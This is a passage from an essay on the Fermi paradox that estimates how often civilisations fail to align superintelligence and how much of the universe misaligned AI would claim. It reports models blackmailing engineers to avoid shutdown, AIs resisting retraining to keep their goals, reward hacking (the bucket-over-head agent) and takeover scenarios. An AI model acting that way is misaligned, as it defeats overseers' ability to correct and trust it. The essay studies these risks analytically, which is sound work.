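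Those civilisations might still be briefly detectable. Kipping recommends surveys that repeatedly photograph the whole sky, such as those of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, and a search for any brief event that known physics can't easily explain. If one of these events turned out to be a civilisation destroying itself, it would show that this can happen, but not that most civilisations end that way. Similarly, the first planets found outside the Solar System orbit a pulsar, but most planets don't. Many people would still take the event as a sign that the filter is ahead of us.

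## Whether other civilisations would face the same alignment problem

We see no sign of other civilisations, but that leaves the misalignment rate, m, almost unconstrained, so any estimate has to start from the reasons an AI might end up with the wrong goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species learns to use tools, survives industry and nuclear weapons, and then has to survive thinking machines. He expects humanity's outcome to depend on our character and determination. If the same is true of other species, m could differ a lot from one kind of species to another, but if the outcome depends mostly on how learning machines work, m would be roughly the same for most species.

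The possible causes of misalignment can be sorted by whether they would still operate if the builders had different bodies, politics and history. A cause that operates in every civilisation could still produce different failure rates, just as gravity acts on every planet but the share of buildings that fall down depends on who builds them.

### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines the "orthogonality thesis" as the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent values for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent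 agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, and not only as impractical theoretical designs.

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. Bostrom replies that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to fully understand moral facts, even if such facts would motivate anyone who did. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) reaches the hopeful conclusion differently. It assumes that old societies or their AIs probably exist and have evolved morally, and it interprets the lack of galaxy-wide engineering as a sign of what they think is right. But we would also see no such engineering if no old societies existed.

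Orthogonality is the best candidate for a universal cause because it applies to all possible minds. But it is a weak claim, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to give an AI in practice. It removes one reason for thinking that m is zero everywhere, though m could still be one in a million or nearly one.

Two species that evolved separately could have more in common with each other than either has with its own AI. Evolved aliens probably care about food, injury and offspring, and social ones may also resent freeloaders and worry about their reputations. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

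### Power is useful for most goals

Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that a few intermediate aims help with many different final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Keeping goals unchanged matters especially here, because a misaligned superintelligence is by definition one that its makers can no longer correct. If they retrain the sand-counting AI to cure diseases, it will count less sand, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining.

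Many of these aims are forms of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea mathematically by supposing that an agent's goals are random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If one choice leaves three outcomes open and another leads only to a fourth, the agent prefers the choice with more options three times out of four, because that is how often its favourite is among them.

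Most real choices are between options that open up different possibilities, such as control of a country's power stations and control of its courts, and which is better depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options, so we often can't predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. We can predict more reliably when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that keeps every outcome within reach is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants. A superintelligence is more likely than most agents to have such an option.

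None of this mathematics depends on the species that built the AI. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that it doesn't establish the conclusion people draw from it, and separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

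Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, an AI that gives enough weight to its makers' welfare won't overthrow them, however useful that would be. Its goals could still be slightly wrong, as in Thorstad's example of an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea.

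This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone. The outcome depends on what the AI cares about and how much, which depends on how its makers build it. Power is universally useful, and this makes a serious mistake in an AI's goals permanent, but something else has to cause the mistake.

### Training rewards behaviour

The most likely source of such mistakes is training. Builders can directly reward only what an AI does, not what it is trying to do. Thorstad cites an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and did this well in training, but in a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

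The second problem should occur wherever builders train an AI by rewarding it, whatever their biology or politics, because any finite record of good behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. A species could avoid it by writing goals directly into its machines, but it would then have to write them correctly.

It is much less clear how serious the resulting mistakes are. Thorstad points out that many examples depend on very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. Thorstad asked one, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

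A system can understand what people want without wanting it too, though, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well without being honest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Those models could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

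Part of the cause may be specific to Earth. Amodei argues that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motives from the human writing they are trained on, and that later training mostly selects among these. That writing includes many stories in which AIs rebel, which might affect how a model expects itself to behave. *How Anthropic aligns its models* reports that the company traced the blackmail to this early training, not to faulty rewards later. A species that had never written such stories wouldn't pass them on to its AIs, although it would pass on whatever else it had written. Many species could therefore use the same training method and produce AIs with different faults.

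Amodei concludes that misalignment is not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but that many strange things can go wrong. His company sells AI models, so his claim that misalignment isn't probable should be treated with some caution. But his general point seems right, and it applies even more to aliens. If people who build AI every day can't predict from first principles how it will behave, nobody can derive a figure for m that holds on other planets.

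### Rivals who race

A civilisation that hurries could fail to solve the alignment problem even if it is solvable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this could happen in a race between the United States and China. If both countries believe that the first superintelligence could bring global dominance, each has a reason to cut back on safety, and the faster one moves, the more reason the other has to hurry. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop an AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.

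A species' risk of losing control of its AI could rise sharply with the number of rival developers, even if each developer is equally careful. Suppose that each developer independently has a 20 per cent chance of skipping some essential safety work, and that anyone who skips it finishes ahead of those who don't and loses control. The species then has a 20 per cent chance of failure with one developer, about 67 per cent with five, and about 89 per cent with ten.

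Natural selection works through competition, so most intelligent species probably have rivalries of some kind. It is harder to say whether rivalry leads to a race, even for humans. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. Amodei is more pessimistic about restraint. He thinks that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and that denying them advanced chips could slow them down by a few years at most.

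If Amodei is right that the prize is too valuable to resist, a race should develop in any civilisation where more than one group can compete. But if racing depends on political choices, as Rendall and colleagues argue, other species may choose differently. The evidence from one pair of countries over a few years can't settle which view is right.

### Biology, coordination and the order of inventions

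A species that coordinates better than humans might have a single AI project and take as long as it needs. This would remove the pressure to race, but it wouldn't guarantee a low m. A single project has no others to compare itself with, and nobody outside it could notice if its leaders were careless. In the example above, a lone developer with a 70 per cent chance of skipping the safety work would do slightly worse than five who each had a 20 per cent chance.

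Lifespan could also affect how much delay a species tolerates. For someone who lives 10,000 years, a century of safety tests is 1 per cent of a lifetime, equivalent to less than a year for a human. People who expect AI to cure their diseases have a strong reason to hurry, because they lose that benefit if it arrives after they die. Long-lived aliens would have less of this reason to hurry. This is plausible, but nobody has evidence about how long technological species usually live or whether longer lives make them more patient.

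The order in which a species invents things may matter more. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind made by copying a person's brain in detail might inherit that person's motives, and perhaps keep some of them even after it became superintelligent. Its goals could also become corrupted during the copying or later improvements. Humans have built powerful AI without first learning to copy brains. A species with simpler brains, or with better microscopes and slower progress in machine learning, might have learned to copy brains first.

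That species would start with AIs whose motives it understood fairly well, which should help. But the advantage might not last, because copied engineers who think a thousand times faster than their originals could soon design other AIs from scratch, leaving the species with the original problem and much less time to solve it. Most of the species would also reject a copied tyrant's motives, however familiar they were. Human language models may fall between copied minds and AIs designed from scratch, if Amodei is right that they inherit much of their character from human writing.

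### Riché's sequence of contests

If most species that build superintelligence are alike, the local causes matter less. In 2025 Maxime Riché argued that the founders of expanding civilisations probably vary much less than possible minds do. By founders, Riché means the smallest group whose characteristics would allow someone to predict most of what the civilisation goes on to do. On Earth, these might be the ten most influential people in AI or the ten thousand most influential. Riché describes a chain of contests that picks them, in most of which the winner takes nearly everything:

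1. **Biochemistry.** The kind of life that produces expanding civilisations soonest claims most of the available space. It is probably based on carbon and water.
2. **Planets.** The winners stay habitable for billions of years and are neither too small to hold an atmosphere nor too large for complex life.
3. **Species.** The first technological species on a planet occupies the best places and prevents others from developing.
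4. **Regions.** Good farmland, energy and natural transport routes let some regions grow faster than others.
5. **Countries.** Those that encourage science and economic freedom pull ahead.
6. **Companies.** The ones that sell digital products on a huge scale have the money and computing power to build AI.
7. **Individuals.** People compete for influence over the first superintelligences.

Riché gives two other reasons why civilisations might be similar. Evolution may repeatedly produce the same solutions, such as pain, hunger and a willingness to punish freeloaders. Disasters such as nuclear war may also remove species that cooperate badly or spend too long in a dangerous stage. Riché also weights each civilisation by the resources its descendants will take, so slow starters count for little.

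Riché acknowledges that the post presenting this case doesn't review the arguments against it. One of them is that evolution and history depend heavily on accidents. A contest reduces the number of candidates on each planet, but it makes planets resemble each other only if the same characteristics win each time. Characteristics that help a group to finish first may well recur across planets, but chance might determine whether the founders care about other species or worry about machines they don't understand. Crows and octopuses suggest that intelligence evolves repeatedly, but not that any particular attitude to risk does.

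All the evidence also comes from one planet, so the seven contests together count as a single observation. Riché cites regular relationships between body size, brain size and speed in animals, but those animals share ancestors and an environment. The later contests are not independent either, because countries and companies on Earth copy and trade with each other.

Hindsight is another problem. Riché lists India, China and Mesopotamia as regions that benefited from geography because their populations grew early, and Europe and America because theirs grew at the right time. With enough categories like these, the theory would have fitted almost any winner. A better test would be whether someone in the year 1000 could have predicted from geography alone where people would build the first superintelligence, and that seems very unlikely.

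Even if the argument is right about the founders, it doesn't determine m. A contest that rewards speed should favour people who take risks with safety, which would raise m. Disasters that remove badly coordinated species would lower it, because the survivors cooperate better. Nobody knows which effect is larger. And if the founders lose control, their AI's goals depend less on their values than on what went wrong in its training, so similar founders could produce very different misaligned AIs.

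Riché thinks we know so little about how founders affect the distant future that we should keep assuming humanity is typical unless it turns out to be strongly unusual. But this is the principle of mediocrity, which people could already use before anyone described the contests. The contests plausibly explain why humanity might be typical in some characteristics, but they are only weak evidence that it is typical in how careful it is with AI.

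### What a 30 per cent risk for humanity implies about others

Suppose someone thinks that if humanity builds superintelligence, there is a 30 per cent chance it will be misaligned, and that humanity is typical in this respect. This could mean that about 30 per cent of civilisations that build superintelligence fail to align it, each for its own reasons. Or alignment could be either manageable for every civilisation or impossible for every civilisation, with a 30 per cent chance that it is impossible.

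Among 1,000 civilisations that build superintelligence, the expected number of failures is 300 on either view. If their outcomes are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 250 and 350. If they all have the same outcome, the number will be either zero or 1,000.

The more that misalignment comes from universal causes, the more closely the fates of different civilisations are linked. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) considers the extreme case, in which superintelligence is both inevitable and impossible to control, so that m is one. (The same page mentions another possibility, that earlier civilisations found a friendly AI too difficult or dangerous to build and never tried. Then b, the fraction that build superintelligence, would be low, and we would have learned little about m.)

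*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, gives a less extreme reason to expect civilisations' fates to be linked. Methods for monitoring AI and preventing it from misbehaving should eventually fail when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if it is pointed out to them. The essay predicts that different methods will fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman. If that is right, a species that had chosen a different method from ours might not do any better, because a superintelligence is by definition much more capable than the species that builds it.

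Most people would want to allow for both shared and separate causes. A common way to do this is to describe beliefs about m with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible rates between zero and one. It has a mean μ, which is the best guess, and a strength s, which is roughly the number of observed cases that the guess is worth. If we then observe n civilisations and f of them fail, the expected rate becomes

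(μs + f) / (s + n)

If the prior has a mean of 0.3 and a strength of 2, observing one failure raises the expected failure rate to (0.6 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.53, while observing one success instead lowers it to 0.6/3, or 0.20. This prior gives a 31 per cent chance that fewer than a tenth of civilisations fail and a 2 per cent chance that more than nine tenths do.

The table shows how the answer depends on the strength. Every row starts from the same 30 per cent.

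| Strength of the prior | Expected rate after one failure | Expected rate after one success | Chance, before any evidence, that ten out of ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (the rate is known to be 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.30 | About 6 in a million |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 2.4 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 25 per cent |
| Almost zero (all succeed or all fail) | 1 | 0 | 30 per cent |

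Two people who give the same estimate of humanity's risk can therefore differ by a factor of about 50,000 in their estimates of the chance that ten civilisations all fail. Surveys about humanity alone can't reveal this disagreement.

The formula also treats humanity as a random draw from all civilisations. The full update would be reasonable if humanity failed because of something that affects every trained AI. If the cause was something peculiar to human politics, the failure would be weaker evidence about other civilisations, and the expected rate should rise by less than the table shows.

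### Which outcomes a civilisation can observe

A civilisation can only observe outcomes that some of its members survive, so if humanity's AI kills everyone, no human will be left to raise the estimate to 0.53.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations build superintelligence and 300 of them lose control of it. In 200 cases the AI kills its makers, and in the other 100 it takes over but lets them live. Someone who polled every surviving species would find 700 successes and 100 failures, so the misalignment rate would appear to be 12.5 per cent when it is actually 30 per cent.

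A single species' own survival is harder to interpret. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), survival counts as ordinary evidence for a lower m, because a universe with a lower m contains more survivors. With the prior of strength 2, the expected m falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), if the reference class contains only people whose civilisations survived the arrival of superintelligence, the expected m stays at 0.30, because everyone in that class observes survival. If the class also includes people who lived before superintelligence, survival lowers the estimate, but by less than under SIA.

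The narrow class seems harder to justify here than it was for the evolution of intelligence. Nobody was around beforehand to predict whether humans would evolve, whereas people alive now can estimate the risk from AI in advance. If they survive something they thought would probably kill them, it would be odd for them to learn nothing from it.

Humanity hasn't built a superintelligence yet, so it has neither succeeded nor failed at aligning one, and its survival to 2026 is no evidence that humans are good at alignment. People can observe how weaker AI systems behave, including when they are misaligned. Because these failures leave everyone alive, survivorship bias doesn't hide them.

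### What humans have learned so far

Recent experiments suggest that alignment training only sometimes carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude directly on situations like those in the blackmail tests. The models did better on the tests but no better in separate audits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* adds that such training makes the tests less useful as a warning, because the score improves while the underlying problem remains.

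Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone is very different from facing a dilemma directly. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

A similar approach failed in an experiment at another company, OpenAI. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through its training. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, the choice of documents made little difference.

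These results suggest that the nature of learning machines doesn't fix m, because the outcome depends so much on what the builders do. That weakens the case for completely shared fates. But the makers of all these models could still correct them, and methods that work on such models may fail on a superintelligence. The more successful methods also relied on written explanations of human ethics, and it is unclear what would replace these for a species with a very different kind of language or morality.

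AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 respondents gave a probability for this outcome. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from zero to 70 per cent.

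A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

None of these figures is an estimate of m. They include disasters that people cause deliberately with AI, and the second survey leaves out a takeover in which few people die. They also allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10 per cent, thinks it all comes from misaligned superintelligence, and gives humanity an even chance of ever building a superintelligence. Those figures imply a 20 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of a superintelligence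 if it built one.

Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did, with a median of 10 per cent and the middle 90 per cent between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Loss of control was named as the most likely cause in 88 per cent of the answers. But the models were trained on much of the same text, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or similar. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than 241 independent judgements would be. Similarly, many civilisations that fail for the same reason provide less evidence about m than the same number that fail independently.

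The researchers' disagreement gives a rough idea of how much observing one failure could change our estimate. Suppose that one of the 1,321 researchers is right about the failure rate for every civilisation, but we don't know which. The expected rate starts at their mean answer, about 16 per cent. After one failure, we weight each researcher's answer p by p, so the expected rate becomes the average of p² divided by the average of p. Given the spread that Kauk reports, this is about 49 per cent. If we observed a success instead, the expected rate would be about 10 per cent. However, the researchers were answering a question about humanity, and many would probably give a different answer for aliens.

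## How much of the universe misaligned superintelligence would shape

The misalignment rate counts every superintelligence once, whether it stays on its home planet or fills a million galaxies. The resource-weighted frequency of misalignment is instead the share of all claimed resources that misaligned superintelligences hold.

### Speed, head starts and appetite

The volume that an unobstructed expansion fills grows as v³, the cube of its speed. As before, a is the chance that a human-stage civilisation leads to an aligned expansion, and m* the chance that it leads to a misaligned one. If the two kinds travel at speeds v<sub>a</sub> and v<sub>m</sub>, the misaligned share of claimed space is roughly

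m* × v<sub>m</sub>³ / (m* × v<sub>m</sub>³ + a × v<sub>a</sub>³)

Suppose both kinds are equally common, but aligned expansions travel at 0.8 of the speed of light and misaligned ones at 0.9. The misaligned share is then 0.729/(0.729 + 0.512), or about 59 per cent. If expansions eventually fill the universe and run into each other, the formula still gives approximately the right split, because it is also the chance that a misaligned expansion reaches a random galaxy first. (It ignores cases where one expansion blocks another's path.)

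| Speed of aligned expansions | Speed of misaligned expansions | Misaligned share, if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 41 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 59 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 85 per cent |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 51 per cent |

There isn't much reason to expect misaligned AIs to expand faster than aligned civilisations. Both would send machines rather than living bodies, and the same physics limits both. An aligned civilisation might prefer to travel slowly, to save energy or to avoid harming inhabited planets. But it could send fast probes to claim distant galaxies and decide later what to do with them. If both travel close to the speed of light, the remaining difference in speed would hardly affect how much of the universe each could shape.

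Misaligned AIs might start expanding sooner, because a species that skips safety work finishes its superintelligence earlier. A head start of a few months could decide which AI takes over a single planet, but it would make almost no difference between AIs from different planets. After five billion years of expansion, a head start of 1,000 years adds only about 0.00006 per cent to the volume an AI has expanded into. A head start of a billion years would nearly double that volume, but skipping safety tests would not save that much time.

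Whether an AI expands at all probably matters more than when or how fast. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* offers one reason for staying small, which is that extra resources may bring less and less benefit. For example, more computing power helps little with the hardest problems. An agent with little use for more resources can trade them away.

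Many human goals seem to have diminishing returns of this kind. In a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill described a large and very happy population that never leaves the Solar System. It would use about one in 10<sup>22</sup> of the stars humanity could affect, but by MacAskill's common-sense intuitions, it would achieve far more than that fraction of everything worth achieving. An AI that serves people with such intuitions might have little reason to expand to other galaxies, while a misaligned AI with the goal of counting as many grains of sand as possible would always have a reason to keep expanding.

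Misaligned AIs may not always be more inclined to expand than aligned civilisations, because some humans have unlimited ambitions and some misaligned AIs may have goals they can satisfy at home. But a difference in expansion could greatly change the share of resources each group controls. Suppose 100 civilisations build superintelligence and 30 lose control of it. If 27 of the misaligned AIs expand at 0.9 of the speed of light, and only 14 of the 70 aligned civilisations expand, at 0.8, misaligned AIs end up with about 73 per cent of claimed space. With the same 30 per cent misalignment rate, if 63 aligned civilisations expand at 0.9 and six misaligned AIs at 0.8, the misaligned share is about 6 per cent.

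### What others would take if humanity never expanded

People deciding which risks to work on also need to know what would happen to humanity's part of the universe if humanity never used it. Riché proposed two hypotheses about this in 2025. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that expanding civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that other expanding civilisations would create about as much value per unit of resources as humanity's would.

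Together, these make up the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which implies that little value would be lost if nothing from Earth ever expanded. Riché uses "value" to mean value to an impartial longtermist, someone who cares mainly about the very long-term future and doesn't favour their own species.

Riché's best estimate for the first hypothesis is that others would eventually take 84 per cent of the resources that humanity leaves unused. The calculation has three steps:

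1. Take an existing estimate of how densely expanding civilisations arise, with all its uncertainty. Riché prefers the Center on Long-Term Risk's simulation and uses Finnveden's earlier estimate as a cautious alternative.
2. For each possible density, work out what fraction of humanity's potential resources nobody else would take.
3. Average these fractions, giving more weight to universes where humanity's decision matters more.

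Most of the result comes from the third step, which depends on how people should make decisions. Under causal decision theory, they count only what their own choice brings about. Under evidential decision theory, they treat their choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, and count the effects of those choices too. A large enough universe contains exact copies of Earth, where exact copies of us make the same decision. Crowded universes generally have more of these copies, so they get more weight. (This stops being true once expansions are so common that few planets still see an empty sky.)

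A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the empty one, humanity could take 100 units of otherwise unused resources. In the crowded one, humanity could take ten units, but others would take nine of those if humanity didn't. Someone who counts only direct effects gives the two universes weights of 100 and 10. The weighted average fraction that would otherwise go unused is then (100 × 1 + 10 × 0.1)/110, or 92 per cent, so others would take 8 per cent. But if the crowded universe has 1,000 times as many copies of Earth, the weights become 100 and 10,000. The unused fraction falls to 11 per cent, and others would take 89 per cent.

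Riché's actual results show the same pattern:

| What the decision-maker counts | Share others would take, from Finnveden's estimate | Share others would take, from the Center's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | Probably below 1 per cent | Probably below 50 per cent |
| Exact copies' effects, weighted by resources | 64 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Exact copies, each counted equally | Probably slightly above 64 per cent | 90 per cent |

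In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché describes 84 per cent as the best estimate under the weakest form of evidential decision theory, in which our choices are linked only to those of exact copies. It is therefore not the probability that humanity has neighbours. The last row of the table is equivalent to using the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), so anyone who accepts SIA as a rule for belief should also expect others to take most of what humanity leaves.

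Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow the evidential one, because much more is at stake if their choice is linked to a vast number of other choices. This resembles the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, in which an enormous number of observers outweighs almost any doubt. Someone who distrusts that reasoning when it is applied to theories of physics should probably distrust it here too.

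One adjustment would raise the 84 per cent figure and another would lower it. First, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humanity, since the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. That species could take over much of humanity's share after a fairly short delay. In the debate Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubted this, because evolution may not tend to repeat technology that builds up over generations. The second adjustment is for the energy wasted as stars burn before anyone arrives to use them. Riché's rough allowance for this lowers the figure to about 79 per cent.

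Soares, an AI researcher, takes a bleaker view of the delay. He writes that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light years away, humanity's death would leave the resources of a sphere of about that radius entirely wasted. That seems too strong. Aliens who could have met humanity halfway could presumably travel the rest of the way, which would take only a few hundred million years longer at close to the speed of light. Many stars burn for tens of billions of years, so most of the resources would still be there.

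### Would they make as much of it?

Suppose others take a fraction c of the resources that humanity leaves, and create k times as much value from each unit as humanity would. The share of value lost if humanity never expands is then

1 − c × k

If c is 0.84, the loss is 16 per cent when k is 1 and 58 per cent when k is 0.5. When k is above about 1.19, the universe is better off without humanity. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that k is close to 1.

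Riché again argues for this from mediocrity and deep uncertainty about the distant future. Even if humans are somewhat unusual, we couldn't say whether that makes their future better or worse, so we have little reason to move k far from 1.

This is a good argument about most characteristics, such as body size or the number of rival countries. It works less well for values, because people judge the future by their own values. If there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values, as moral anti-realists believe, a future that humans shape is more likely to contain what humans value. Finnveden made this point in 2019 but was unsure how much it mattered, because civilisations' goals might converge to some extent.

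Riché argues in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* that an impartial person shouldn't favour something merely because humans value it. If being valued by humans makes a thing matter, then being valued by aliens should make it matter too. But someone who counts whatever aliens value needs a reason not to count whatever a misaligned superintelligence values. One possible reason is that the AI may not be conscious, but some aliens may not be either.

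At Tremlett's symposium, the AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John objected that humans can steer their own future towards the outcomes they judge best, but can't control what aliens do. John also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones, so steering could matter enormously. Riché replied that the hypothesis is about how much value each kind of civilisation can be expected to produce, not how much anyone can change it. Aliens can also steer their own futures, so this ability doesn't set humanity apart unless humans use it unusually well.

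MacAskill raised a related difficulty. If humans can raise the value of their future above V or let it fall below V, it is unclear which of these values to assign to a typical alien civilisation. He would instead ask whether humanity's prospects are better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilisation. Riché accepted that this matters if our actions have large, predictable effects on the future, as the actions of people who choose the first superintelligence's values might. For most people's actions, he expects the difference to be tiny.

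### Are humans unusually compassionate?

People who think humanity might be better than average most often mention compassion. In 2015 the essayist Brian Tomasik called humans outliers in their degree of compassion. He thought it plausible that a random species would care less about compassion, because it would probably value something else more. He guessed that bonobos might have built a kinder civilisation than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a crueller one.

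Tomasik also considered the argument that any species able to colonise space must be good at cooperating, and so would probably be fairly peaceful. He replied that it might cooperate through dictatorship, or through strong loyalty that doesn't extend beyond the group. His comparison doesn't entirely favour humans, because the minds that humans create may be more like our own, and so more capable of what we would recognise as suffering.

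In 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies how to reduce future suffering, was more doubtful about human compassion. Humans have extended their concern from their own tribe to foreigners and, to some degree, other animals. They have also committed genocide and built a rapidly growing system of factory farms, and they are unusual among primates in how much of their aggression is planned. DiGiovanni considers all such arguments weak, because humanity is the only species in the sample.

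He also asks where impartial concern for others comes from. If it is a by-product of cooperation, which natural selection favours in many social species, aliens may well have it too. If it came from particular human cultures, it could be rare, unless economic development tends to produce such cultures. Species that don't care about suffering might also have no interest in causing it, so their futures could contain less of both what humans value and what they dread.

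A selection effect also makes humans' high opinion of their own compassion weak evidence that they are better than average, even by a standard that many species would accept. People who ask whether aliens are compassionate enough must already care about compassion. A species that valued honour or obedience most would ask whether aliens had enough of that instead, and would probably conclude that it was itself exceptional.

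### Soares's odds for aliens and their AI

Soares thinks aliens will probably do better than humanity at alignment. He makes what he calls a wild guess that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and admits he doesn't have much of an argument for the figure. He considers the problem hard, but not so hard that most species would fail. He thinks many aliens could be more intelligent or better coordinated than humans by the time they reach our level of technology, and a species with a hive mind might have no reason to rush.

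He also estimates who would eventually control humanity's part of the universe if humanity never built superintelligence:

| Who ends up in control | Soares's probability |
|---|---|
| Evolved aliens | 50 per cent |
| Misaligned AI that aliens built | 30 per cent |
| Humans | 20 per cent |

When outsiders take over, then, they are misaligned AIs about 38 per cent of the time. This estimate of the resource-weighted frequency in one region is close to his estimate of one third for species because he expects both kinds of outsider to be about equally able to take the territory.

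Soares thinks the best outcome would be a superintelligence that carries out what humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. Humans without superintelligence come second, a random alien species whose AI does what that species would want on reflection comes third, and a random misaligned AI comes last. He expects a large drop in value at each step.

Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI partly because he expects evolved species to have more in common with each other than with an AI. He also thinks conscious aliens are much more likely than conscious AIs. He gives odds of one to two or one to three that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are conscious. He is about 90 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred random superintelligences would be conscious.

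He thinks many aliens might kill us if we were weak, and that the very worst futures are more likely to come from conscious aliens than from AIs with no interest in anyone's feelings. But he expects mature civilisations to trade rather than fight, because by the time they meet they will have equally advanced technology and no easy way to destroy each other. If he's right, a misaligned superintelligence would keep the space it reached first but wouldn't conquer its neighbours.

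Soares's ranking of aliens above misaligned AI is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on how people build AI. If a misaligned superintelligence kept some of the motives that language models pick up from human writing, its goals might be less foreign to us than he expects. Likewise, if aliens trained AI on their own writing, it might keep some of their motives. But a future shaped by only fragments of human values could be nearly worthless, or worse if those fragments included cruelty.

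### Extinction and misaligned expansion

Existence Neutrality has disputed consequences for what people should work on, because an extinct species leaves space for others and an expanding misaligned AI doesn't. To see the difference, suppose humanity could take 100 units of resources. Aligned civilisations of any species create one unit of value from each, and misaligned AIs create none. If humanity leaves the space empty, others take 84 units, and misaligned AIs take 30 per cent of those. The value that results is:

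| What happens on Earth | If others would take 84 units | If nobody else is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| An aligned expansion | 100 | 100 |
| Extinction, with no expansion | About 59 | 0 |
| A misaligned expansion | 0 | 0 |

An AI that killed everybody on Earth and then stopped working would belong in the middle row. An AI's effect on the rest of the universe depends mostly on whether it expands, not on whether it kills its makers. It might expand and leave them alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes over but conserves humans, as humans have conserved giant pandas. The species would survive, but its long-term future would have almost no value.

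Many discussions combine the last two rows. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, for instance, calculates the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. It counts a takeover by a valueless superintelligence as a failure to survive, like a deadly pandemic. This simplification is sensible if humanity is alone, because both rows are then zero in the right-hand column. If humanity has neighbours, combining the rows hides the difference between 59 and 0.

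John asked at the symposium whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilisation take over. Riché replied that it wouldn't, because some aliens will succeed in aligning their AI. Humanity before it builds superintelligence is comparable to an alien species at the same stage, but a misaligned AI is comparable only to the AIs that aliens fail to align.

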